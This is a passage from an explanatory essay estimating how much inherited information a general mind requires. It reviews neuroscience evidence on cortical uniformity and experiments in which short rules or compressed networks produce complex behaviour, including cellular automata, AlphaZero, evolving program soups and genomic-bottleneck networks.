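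Most of those marmosets were adults, so experience could have caused some of the differences. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* maps more than 18 million cells from eight areas of the human fetal cortex. Most areas shade gradually into one another, but by week 20 of pregnancy there is already a sharp border between the primary and secondary visual areas. Experience can't explain that border, so at least some of the map is present long before a child sees anything.

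The cortex of young ferrets shows both a common plan and local differences. *Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development* describes recordings of spontaneous activity in five areas, from the primary visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex, all of which had the same patchy organisation. A follow-up, *Developmental maturation of millimeter-scale functional networks across brain areas*, reports that the areas changed in roughly similar ways over three weeks, but to different extents.

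Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, denies that the cortex is one template at different scales. The primary visual cortex has a dense fourth layer, for example, while an area that detects motion has thick fifth and sixth layers. Seol concedes that anatomy alone doesn't reveal which algorithm an area uses. This also limits the case for uniformity, since similar circuits may compute different things. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, proposes a specific algorithm, in which the cortex constantly predicts its input and learns from how its activity changes when the real input arrives. O'Reilly's simulation with spiking neurons learns a wide range of tasks, which shows that cortex-like circuits could use one general method but doesn't show that the real cortex does.

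Overall, the anatomy moderately favours a shared basic circuit that inherits different settings in different areas.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

The best-known experiments on this question changed the input to one area of the cortex. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex had patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex normally does. Its internal connections also looked more like those of visual cortex, although the surgery had not touched the cortex itself.

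A later experiment tested whether the animals could use this input. The researchers trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect lights presented to the rewired hemisphere after the researchers destroyed its normal visual pathway. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly lost this ability.

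Cannell takes this as evidence that auditory cortex can become visual cortex if it receives visual data, although he notes that it doesn't work quite as well. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, disagree because the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require the new map of angles, and because the auditory and visual cortex have similar circuits to begin with. But their explanation, that both areas apply a similar operation to whatever input they get, is close to Mountcastle's idea. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex would have done as well, so the experiments are fairly strong evidence for a common method in the primary sensory areas but provide little evidence about the rest of the brain.

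### What visual cortex does in blind people

In people who are blind from an early age, the visual cortex responds to touch, sound and language. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer urge caution because such pulses can affect other parts of the brain, and these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch area did.

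They also argue that many visual areas keep their usual function and change only their source of information. An area that responds to pictures of body parts in sighted people responds to hand shapes felt by touch in blind people. An area for faces responds when people blind from birth touch a face. Experiments on cats that became deaf soon after birth also support this view. When researchers cooled an area that normally locates sounds, temporarily switching it off, the deaf cats could hardly locate visual targets on the opposite side. Hearing cats had no such trouble. But cooling a visual area stopped both groups from doing the task, so the auditory cortex hadn't taken over vision.

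Language and mathematics are harder to explain in this way. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which the visual cortex of people blind from birth responds more strongly to more complex sentences, and its response to mathematical problems varies with their difficulty. Some of these responses are weaker in people who lost their sight as adults. Makin and Krakauer attribute most such findings to weak inputs that sighted people also have, or to confounds in the experiments. Xiao and colleagues reply that strengthening these inputs doesn't seem enough to explain responses that depend on the task and its difficulty.

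This flexibility has clear limits. Children who have cataracts removed as late as age 12 can see something immediately, and some visual illusions fool them, so other functions evidently hadn't taken over all of their visual cortex. Babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often have lifelong disabilities. Some develop normal language, but they mostly use the right-hemisphere counterparts of the usual left-hemisphere areas, and these counterparts already take part in language in healthy people.

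The evidence from blindness moderately favours a flexible learner, but one whose inherited connections strongly influence what each area learns.

### Losing faces and nothing else

Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. People with a much rarer condition can recognise faces but not objects. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* presents this as strong evidence that humans have no general method of recognition. A commenter on Cannell's post adds that specialised regions appear in mostly the same places across people and even across species.

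Selective losses can be misleading, however, because a part needed for only one of the tasks tested may not be specialized for that task. Seol describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an old computer chip with about 3,510 transistors. Removing certain transistors stopped the game *Donkey Kong* but not another game. Those transistors performed general operations that *Donkey Kong* happened to use and the other game didn't.

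Even a specialised region may be the product of learning. Damage to a particular part of the visual cortex can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech intact, and the region is in nearly the same place in all readers. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution can't have produced a region specifically for reading. Reading must use an area whose existing connections happen to suit it.

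Face recognition is more likely to be inherited, because our ancestors have needed it for millions of years. But learning matters too. In one study, white babies could tell apart faces from four ethnic groups at three months, but only faces from their own group at nine months. The post cites this narrowing as evidence against a general method, but we would also expect it from a learner that adapts to the faces it sees most often.

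Face blindness is therefore strong evidence that the adult brain has specialised parts, but only weak evidence that people inherit the programs these parts run.

### Training and recently invented skills

If the brain used one method for everything, we might expect practice at one task to improve performance at others. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues tested this in 2010 with more than 11,000 volunteers. For six weeks, some practised reasoning and planning tasks, some practised memory, attention and mathematics, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. People got better at the tasks they had practised, but the researchers found no transfer to other tasks, even closely related ones.

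This is weaker evidence for an ensemble than it seems. The commenter with the three possibilities observes that a chess player mostly learns about arrangements of chess pieces, which helps little in the board game Go even if the same process learns both games. Six weeks of practice adds knowledge but may not improve the learning process. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which slightly favours a shared method. But anything that affects the whole brain, such as health or schooling, could also explain this pattern.

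The short time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is a common but weak argument for a general method. Even at one bit per generation, selection could have added about 31 kilobytes since then. A simple inherited circuit might take only 200 bytes, which is enough for a crude face detector made of a grid of 20 by 20 brightness values at four bits each. About 150 such circuits would fit in 31 kilobytes. The short time also doesn't limit how many special parts the common ancestor already had.

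Recently invented skills are much better evidence. People learn to do algebra, write programs and fly aircraft, and natural selection has not had time to produce a circuit for any of these skills. This is strong evidence against a fixed set of inherited skills, but it doesn't show whether the brain uses one process directly or builds a new special process for each skill.

### Thousands of cell types, mostly outside the cortex

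Biologists can now sort brain cells by the genes each cell is using. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes 5,322 types in 338 subclasses in the mouse brain. This variety is very uneven, which weakens the support it seems to give Minsky. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* finds remarkably high diversity in the midbrain, the hindbrain and the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hunger, body temperature and sexual behaviour. By contrast, *Conservation and divergence of cortical cell organization in human and mouse* sorts the neurons of the human cortex into only 13 subclasses, four inhibitory and nine excitatory, though most of these divide further.

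Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains this pattern with a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. In this theory, the cortex and a few other regions form a learning subsystem that starts out with little useful knowledge. A mostly fixed "steering subsystem", made up mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies reflexes and rewards. It has its own simple visual system, which can detect movement and faces before the cortex has learned what a face is. If the steering subsystem makes a baby look at faces, the cortex gets plenty of examples to learn from. The theory also explains why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

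The details are speculative. The number of cell types also depends on how finely researchers divide them, and two types that use different genes may do similar work. Still, the atlases are fairly strong evidence that animals inherit many special parts, and moderate evidence that most of these are outside the cortex.

### How much of the genome each part would need

This evidence best fits a brain that combines one general learning method with many inherited special parts. The cortex seems to use variations on one basic design and to learn most of its special skills. Inherited connections guide what each area learns, and older parts of the brain supply reflexes, rewards and crude detectors.

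We can roughly estimate the length of such a design. A widely used map divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. Suppose the cortex has 100 cell types, after subdividing the 13 subclasses, and that its neurons differ between areas in the 13 electrical properties that Feyerabend and colleagues compared. For the older regions, we can use the mouse's 5,300 cell types, although that count includes cortical types. Identifying most mouse types takes a combination of at least three genes, and picking three out of about 20,000 takes 43 bits. If each type connects to 50 others, the connections add about 1,600 bits and the electrical properties add 130.

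| Part | Assumption | Bytes | Share of the DNA under selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule and model of a neuron | two pages of code | 4,000 | under 0.01% |
| Wiring within cortical areas | 20 bits for each pair of cell types | 25,000 | 0.04% |
| Connections between cortical areas | 10 bits for each pair of areas | 40,000 | 0.07% |
| Different settings for each area | 10 bits for each property of each subclass | 38,000 | 0.06% |
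| Crude detectors and reflexes | 1,000, at 200 bytes each | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Special circuits in older regions | about 1,800 bits for each cell type | 1.2 million | 2% |

The shares assume 62 million bytes of DNA under selection. The total is about 1.5 million bytes, or two and a half books, and the cortex accounts for only about 50 pages. Any of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even ten times the total would fit easily in that space. A cortex with no shared method would have much less room. If all the DNA under selection went to its 180 areas, each could have an inherited program of about 340,000 bytes, with nothing left for the rest of the body.

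What a person learns probably takes up far more space than these inherited parts. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) cites an estimate that people store one or two bits a second in permanent memory. Over a long life, this comes to a couple of gigabits, or more than 400 books.

The table leaves out the molecular machinery that grows neurons and guides their fibres, which Cannell thinks takes up most of the brain's share of the genome. A computer program could replace much of this with ordinary code. It might also do without many of the special circuits, such as those that control breathing and body temperature. But nobody knows which of the other circuits a person needs to become generally intelligent, and nobody has built a working mind from a list like this one.

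## Experiments that grow structure from short rules

Several computer experiments show that a few bytes or kilobytes of rules can produce a great deal of structure. Researchers write the seed for these experiments and can count every step, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the brain to see how short its seed could have been. None of the experiments has produced general intelligence, so they don't show whether a short seed could do that with a feasible amount of computation.

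### Random and structural information

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Suppose someone wants to send a large data set in as few bits as possible. The first part of the message is a program that gives a probability to every possible data set. The second part fills in whatever the program doesn't predict, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the program gave the actual data a probability of p. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, the sender picks the one with the smallest total of

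length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where X is the data and the average covers all the data sets that the source might produce. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer.

A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just assigns the same probability to every string. Their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A million zeros have very little of either.

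The output of a good pseudorandom generator counts as noise, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. No fast program can distinguish it from coin flips without the starting number, so an observer with limited computing time has nothing to learn from it.

Sophistication also separates structure from noise, but it ignores running time. Adding a time limit doesn't work, because Finzi and colleagues show that a small interpreter that cuts off every program after a set time would then count as the whole structure of any string, and everything else would count as detail.

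### Reading structure off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments use neural networks instead. A direct count of a network's weights can greatly overstate how much it has learned, so Finzi and colleagues describe the training that produced the network. Their simpler method works like this:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks.
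2. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the network's current predictions. The cost in bits is the network's loss, a standard measure of how badly it predicts.
3. Both train their networks on that piece, so the networks stay identical, and they repeat the process.

At the end the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the same data with the finished network, is an estimate of the network's description length. This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from three bits per token to one over a million tokens (the units into which the data are divided), the area is a million bits. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss drops at once.

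This estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and nothing guarantees that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. A second method avoids both problems. A "teacher" network trains on the real data, and a "student" network learns from examples that the teacher generates. Encoding those examples takes only enough bits to cover the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's, and the result is an explicit program for rebuilding the student. The second method typically takes two to ten times as long as the first. The first, simpler method usually gives figures several times larger, but the two mostly rank data sets in the same order.

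### Three rules of eight bits each

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of them 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight bits, one for each combination, and there are 256 rules.

Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. Each first row had already evolved for 1,000 steps from a random start, which removed the initial disorder. Finzi and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, with one to nine layers to predict the final row from the first. The measurements cover 100 million tokens of final rows.

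| Rule | A cell's new value | Random information | Structure | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | little | little | quickly reaches its minimum |
| 30 | its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | the maximum | none | makes no progress |
| 54 | its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | medium | high | falls slowly and keeps falling |

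Rule 15 moves the row one place to the right at each step and reverses every cell. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so if the ends of the row join up, the final row is the first one shifted by 48 places. A network can learn this shift quickly.

Rules 30 and 54 differ only in that the cell and its left neighbour swap roles. Under rule 30, a change in one cell spreads along the row, and after 48 steps a cell's value can depend on all 64 starting cells. Nobody knows a general shortcut for this calculation. The networks evidently couldn't carry out all the steps internally, so the result was effectively noise for them.

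Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The loss kept falling because a network can learn to recognise one kind of pattern, then learn its speed, then learn what happens when it meets another, and each step improves the network's predictions a little.

The three programs are the same length and run for the same number of steps, so neither length nor running time explains the difference. A short program that produces intelligence would also have to be the right one, and a small change to it could turn its output into noise. Some of the structure that such rules produce is useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which networks trained on rules in the same class as rule 54 did better on later tasks than networks trained on other rules.

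### Learning more than the rules contain

The networks trained on rule 54 learned far more than eight bits of structure. In another experiment, with 64 steps, one kind of network predicted the final row directly, while another wrote out 16 rows on the way, four steps apart. With a small computing budget, the direct network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it repeatedly.

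So the network used the long list of patterns and collisions in place of computation it couldn't carry out. A full description of what a person knows about the world may be long for a similar reason, since nobody can predict the weather or a conversation by simulating atoms. Finzi and colleagues accept that natural data might have much simpler descriptions, but they expect those descriptions to require more computation than any physical observer could do.

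Prediction can also require skills that the generating program never uses. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first, but the reader has to work out who it was. In a simple version of this problem, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. Generating the data required only running the rule and deleting those cells. To predict the data well, the network had to infer the missing cells, apparently by considering every combination and ruling out those that didn't fit. As more cells were hidden, epiplexity rose and the computation needed for training grew exponentially.

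An easier version used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A table set the probability of each symbol based on the one before it, and the researchers hid parts of the table. The networks learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence so far, although the program that produced the sequences did no such estimating.

Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not how useful it is, but in one test the two went together. The researchers trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Putting the position first led to higher epiplexity. After some further training, those networks were clearly better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

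The figures are also estimates for transformers trained in a particular way, and some other program might describe the data more briefly. The proofs are much weaker than the experiments. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, up to a constant factor. For a million bits, that logarithm is only about 20. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimation method gives a signal that takes little compute and that a network could train on directly.

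### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known case of a short program that produces a large and capable network. It learned chess without any human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses this output to explore several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

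The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, according to Finzi and colleagues. The learning algorithm would probably fit into tens of kilobytes, even if written without software libraries. The finished network contains tens of millions of numbers and plays better than any person. Because it was trained without outside data, its Kolmogorov complexity can't be much more than the combined length of the rules, the algorithm and the random seed, so almost all the apparent information in the network came from computation.

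For chess, DeepMind used about 5,000 of its specialised TPU chips for nine hours to generate the games. At the chips' top speed, this is about 1.5 × 10²² operations, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ a second could finish in around four hours. A much simpler program could play perfectly by working backwards from every possible ending, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If the same computer evaluated 10¹⁸ positions a second, it would need about a billion times the age of the universe. Chess therefore gives three points on the curve of program length against computation:

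| Method | What the program contains | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive analysis | the rules and a short procedure | about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions |
| AlphaZero before training | the rules and a learning algorithm | about 1.5 × 10²² operations before it plays well |
| AlphaZero after training | the rules, a search and tens of millions of numbers | seconds or minutes per move |

This is strong evidence that a short seed can reach superhuman ability in one closed domain with a practical amount of computation, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence. The rules of chess simulate the game perfectly and determine who has won, whereas nobody has a short, fast simulation of the world or an agreed score for acting well in it. DeepMind also trained separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The learning algorithm is short partly because researchers had spent decades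 working out what to put in it.

Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, extends self-play to language models. The model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. It did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero" means that this last stage of training used no such problems. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so its success doesn't show what a short seed could do without such data.

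### Why artificial evolution tends to stall

Unlike AlphaZero, whose designers gave it a goal, artificial evolution can work without one, as natural selection does. Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray created around 1990, began with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself. The program's descendants mutated and competed for memory and processor time. Some soon became parasites, which used their neighbours' copying code to reproduce. A later system, Avida, also gave programs extra processor time for solving small computational problems.

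Both systems produced many new kinds of organism at first and then stopped. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms by estimating how many of their instructions affected how they behaved towards other organisms. He gave longer organisms proportionally more processor time so that length was not a handicap. Over a run of six billion instructions, organisms grew to as many as 526 instructions long, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor had about 70 instructions' worth of information, or 350 bits, while one late descendant was 397 instructions long but had only about 34 instructions' worth.

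The usual explanation is that the organisms quickly adapt to a simple environment and then have nothing left to adapt to. Complexity rose in Avida when the experimenters supplied a series of arithmetic tasks. Standish acknowledges that his run may have been too short, and that Earth may be a misleading comparison because observers can exist only where evolution led to complex life. The problem remains unsolved. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) takes the difficulty of building models that keep evolving as a sign of serious gaps in our understanding of natural evolution.

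*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models designed to remove the ceiling. A hash function, a formula whose output looks random, scores patterns of any size, and higher-scoring patterns replace lower-scoring ones. Larger patterns have many more variants, so there is nearly always a better score to find. Growth was somewhat limited in the first version, and a version on a grid didn't adapt meaningfully, but growth continued in later versions. However, the review measures complexity by pattern size, and a hash score doesn't reward any useful ability, so the result is closer to Tierra's lengthening programs than to an increase in skill.

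These failures matter for Yudkowsky's simulated tournament because he assumes that its organisms keep getting more intricate. A short program that copies, mutates and selects is easy to write, but nobody yet knows what else it needs to keep producing new abilities, or how many bits that would take.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a working replicator, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. Its "soup" contained 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each round the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and the experimenters set no goal and gave no rewards.

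In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Those rounds contain about a billion pairings of at most 8,192 steps each, or fewer than 10¹³ steps in total. Few of the replicators could have been there from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Mutations weren't necessary, since about half of the runs with no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings also had a takeover.

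The choice of language made a large difference. In a version of Forth, replicators took over nearly all runs within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, they never appeared, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes, and one in a modified version of the language still took 25. If all 200 bits of the 25-byte program had to be right, finding it by chance would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts. The researchers suspect that the length of SUBLEQ replicators is an important part of why none appeared, but not the whole reason.

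They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Some of the same researchers revised this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which uses a detector that finds a replicator when it first appears instead of when it takes over. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before it produced one, while sampling uniformly random programs took 29 million. But random sampling took only 450,000 when half of the bytes were instructions, and 94,000 when one helpful byte value was added to that half. Interaction is therefore not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although they need it to spread.

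A hint can also greatly shorten the search. A sentence or two about which bytes to prefer reduced it from 29 million to 94,000, a factor of about 300.

Copying is a long way from intelligence. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get programs to do something useful as well as copy themselves. The experiment used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, written for the Z80, an old microprocessor that can't multiply directly. The programs were divided into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial to calculate. A correct answer raised a program's chance of interacting with another program but didn't copy it, so it still had to evolve a way to copy itself.

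Over a million rounds, self-copying and arithmetic evolved together. The first replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Shorter replicators then took over, leaving bytes free for arithmetic. Solving harder polynomials required a little mixing between the groups, because solutions to easy tasks served as starting points for difficult ones. When the researchers gave the entire population the same task, the programs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers.

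A full run at the maximum number of steps takes around 10¹⁵ instructions, a tiny fraction of the tournament's 10⁶⁰ steps. The results were also modest. Cicala and colleagues say that the tasks were relatively simple and all of one kind, and that 32 bytes put a hard limit on the solutions. A control version with built-in copying solved more of the difficult tasks, so evolving replication from scratch did not help solve problems. The experiment shows that useful programs can evolve from noise, but the experimenters still had to provide a suitable range of tasks.

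### Searching for the learning rule itself

A seed could also search for a better way to learn. In 2020 Google's AutoML-Zero started from empty programs and a library of basic mathematical operations. Its evolutionary search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change.

A rule found by search can be very short. In 2023 a search by Google researchers found Lion, a method for updating a network's weights that competes with the best hand-designed ones. It keeps a running average of the direction in which each weight should move, combines this with the latest direction, and moves every weight up or down by the same amount. The core of the rule takes about three lines of code. The search used as much computing as a single TPU chip does in about 3,000 days, so even a very short rule can be hard to find. *Searching the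 Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) also looks for compact equations, but takes its building blocks from rules that people already use.

Other searches produce long rules. DiscoRL (2025) searches for methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and the update rule it finds is a neural network. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) explains that many agents use the same rule on different tasks, and the search adjusts the rule to increase their long-term rewards. The program that starts the search may be short, but the rule it finds consists of a long list of learned numbers.

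Some recent searches use language models to write the candidate rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) barred standard mechanisms to get unfamiliar algorithms. After further tuning of their settings, the resulting rules were competitive on several tasks from Gymnasium, a common set of tests. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) cut the time needed to test candidates to about 87 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 1,300 hours for testing them all in full. But this figure excludes the time spent training the language model, which had already learned from a great deal of human work on learning algorithms. A seed without that model would need to find the same ideas some other way.

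All these searches can reject a bad candidate after a fairly short test. A rule that might grow into a general mind could look useless until it had run for a very long time, so testing each candidate could take far more computation.

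## Experiments that shrink a working network to a small description

Researchers have also started with a network that can already do a task and looked for a smaller description of it. If the smaller version still works, its size in bits is an upper limit on the information required for the task, though the true minimum could be far lower.

### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues built an artificial genomic bottleneck out of two networks. The large one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the small one acts as the genome, holding a rule for wiring the large one. Each neuron in the large network has a short binary label. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the large network's connections.

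The training is a cycle of three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the genome network to reproduce the weights that result.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the genome network's version of them, and start again.

For the image tasks, the researchers ran this cycle 500 times. The cycle favours wiring that works and follows a simple pattern, so the results don't show that a network trained in the ordinary way would shrink as much.

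| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 percent on either task, no better than guessing. Shuffling the generated weights also brought the digit score down to chance, so the genome network had captured the weights' arrangement and not just their typical sizes. The method also worked for video games. In *BeamRider*, a shooting game, a network of 3.3 million weights still played very well from the start after being compressed about 3,500-fold.

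The smallest digit genome contains 613 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 2.5 kilobytes, little more than a page of a book.

The compression ratios are less impressive than they look, because they depend on how oversized the original network was. A simple linear classifier, which adds up the pixels with a different set of weights for each digit, has only 7,850 numbers and gets about 92 percent of the digits right. The genome network that scores 94 percent has 1,973 numbers, which makes it 322 times smaller than the network it generates but only about four times smaller than the linear classifier.

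### Compressed skills and compressed learners

A compressed skill is a small description of a system that already performs some task, while a compressed learner is a small description of a system that can learn new skills from experience. The difference matters because people have to learn most of what makes them generally capable.

The genome networks mainly stored skills in compressed form. A large network that started from a genome had a higher score at first, but from there it improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score through training. The genome also didn't contain the learning method, standard backpropagation, which the researchers' code supplied. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest compressing the learning rules along with the wiring in future work.

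The results on new tasks were mixed. With a genome trained on handwritten digits, a network learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one with random weights. A genome trained on photographs cut the time needed to learn house numbers from twenty passes through the data to about one, as did transferring all of the original weights. The genome therefore kept whatever made those weights useful for the new task, with 92 times fewer numbers.

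Most of this benefit probably came from the early layers, which tend to detect general features such as edges. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the compressed version learned faster than the uncompressed one. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.

A network controlling a simulated running animal also adapted better when compressed. Without compression, it often learned odd tricks, such as sliding the animal on its chin, while the compressed version ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50 percent, the compressed version recovered much faster. The researchers think this was because the uncompressed network's tricks no longer worked and it had to unlearn them. The network had only 6,092 weights, and the compression was only about fivefold.

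These results are fairly good evidence that compression can preserve features that related tasks share, but much weaker evidence that it can preserve a general ability to learn.

### The 400,000-fold figure

Alexei Koulakov, one of the researchers, compares these ratios with biology in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*. He says the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, or 32 years of high-definition video, while the genome can hold about one hour. This amounts to 400,000-fold compression, which he says current technology can't match.

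The arithmetic is about right, since 280 terabytes is roughly 370,000 times the genome's 750 million bytes. But most of the detail in an adult's wiring doesn't come from the genome. The experiments measured what a network could do before it learned anything, so the fair comparison would be with a newborn's abilities.

Enlarging the network can also raise the ratio without making the network more capable. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genome network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so the ratio can rise indefinitely as the large network grows.

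*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. A small network generates the connections between the modules. In the harder of two memory tasks, the chain reads a string of bits and must output whether the last *n* bits contain an odd number of ones, for every *n* up to some maximum. Each new module handles the next value of *n*.

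A network with 80 neurons per module and a maximum of 40 bits has about 243,000 connections between modules. Based on the published design, the small network that generates them has roughly 3,000 numbers, about one-eightieth as many. Its size hardly changes as the chain gets longer, because it generates similar connections at every link. Corresponding connections in different modules had correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 when the researchers trained the connections directly.

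The generated networks were also more robust to random changes in their connections, at least when the modules were small. However, training was less reliable, and some generating networks took a long time to start improving. Both experiments trained the genome network with backpropagation, which evolution cannot use.

A programmer could solve the task in a line or two of code, so even 3,000 numbers is far more than it needs. The experiment shows that a short rule can build a long chain of parts when every part does nearly the same job, but a mind might need parts that do very different jobs.

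### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Abstract puzzles are a better test of learning because each one has a new rule. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, such as every object moving one square to the right. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

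*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It begins with a network of 76,000 random weights, which turns a block of random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. To reproduce the puzzle exactly, a program would also need a code for the block of random numbers and a list of corrections for any errors in the known grids. CompressARC adjusts the network to make the code and the corrections as short as possible. The missing answer needs no corrections, so the network can fill it with anything. But if the shortest description of the examples uses the rule behind them, the network will usually apply the same rule to the answer.

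In one puzzle, the colour of a box depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 350 training steps, the network coloured most of the boxes correctly. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of its input still contained any information. They recorded the positions of the dividing lines and which colour went with each direction, which is close to how a person would describe the rule.

CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained under the same conditions solved 0.75 percent.

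CompressARC is closer to a compressed learner than the genome networks are. Its weights start out random, and it learns a different rule for each puzzle it solves. But its success depends heavily on its hand-designed architecture. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat all colours and orientations alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a grid by one square. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to help choose these features. The system fails when it lacks an operation that a puzzle needs. For example, it can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one.

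The method also doesn't literally find a short program for each puzzle. The quantity it minimises leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which would take about 300,000 bits even at four bits each. Writing out four pairs of grids of the largest size, 30 by 30, takes only about 24,000 bits. The good results are evidence that a preference for short codes helps a network find the right rule, but they don't show that the whole program is short.

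### Small networks with enormous tables

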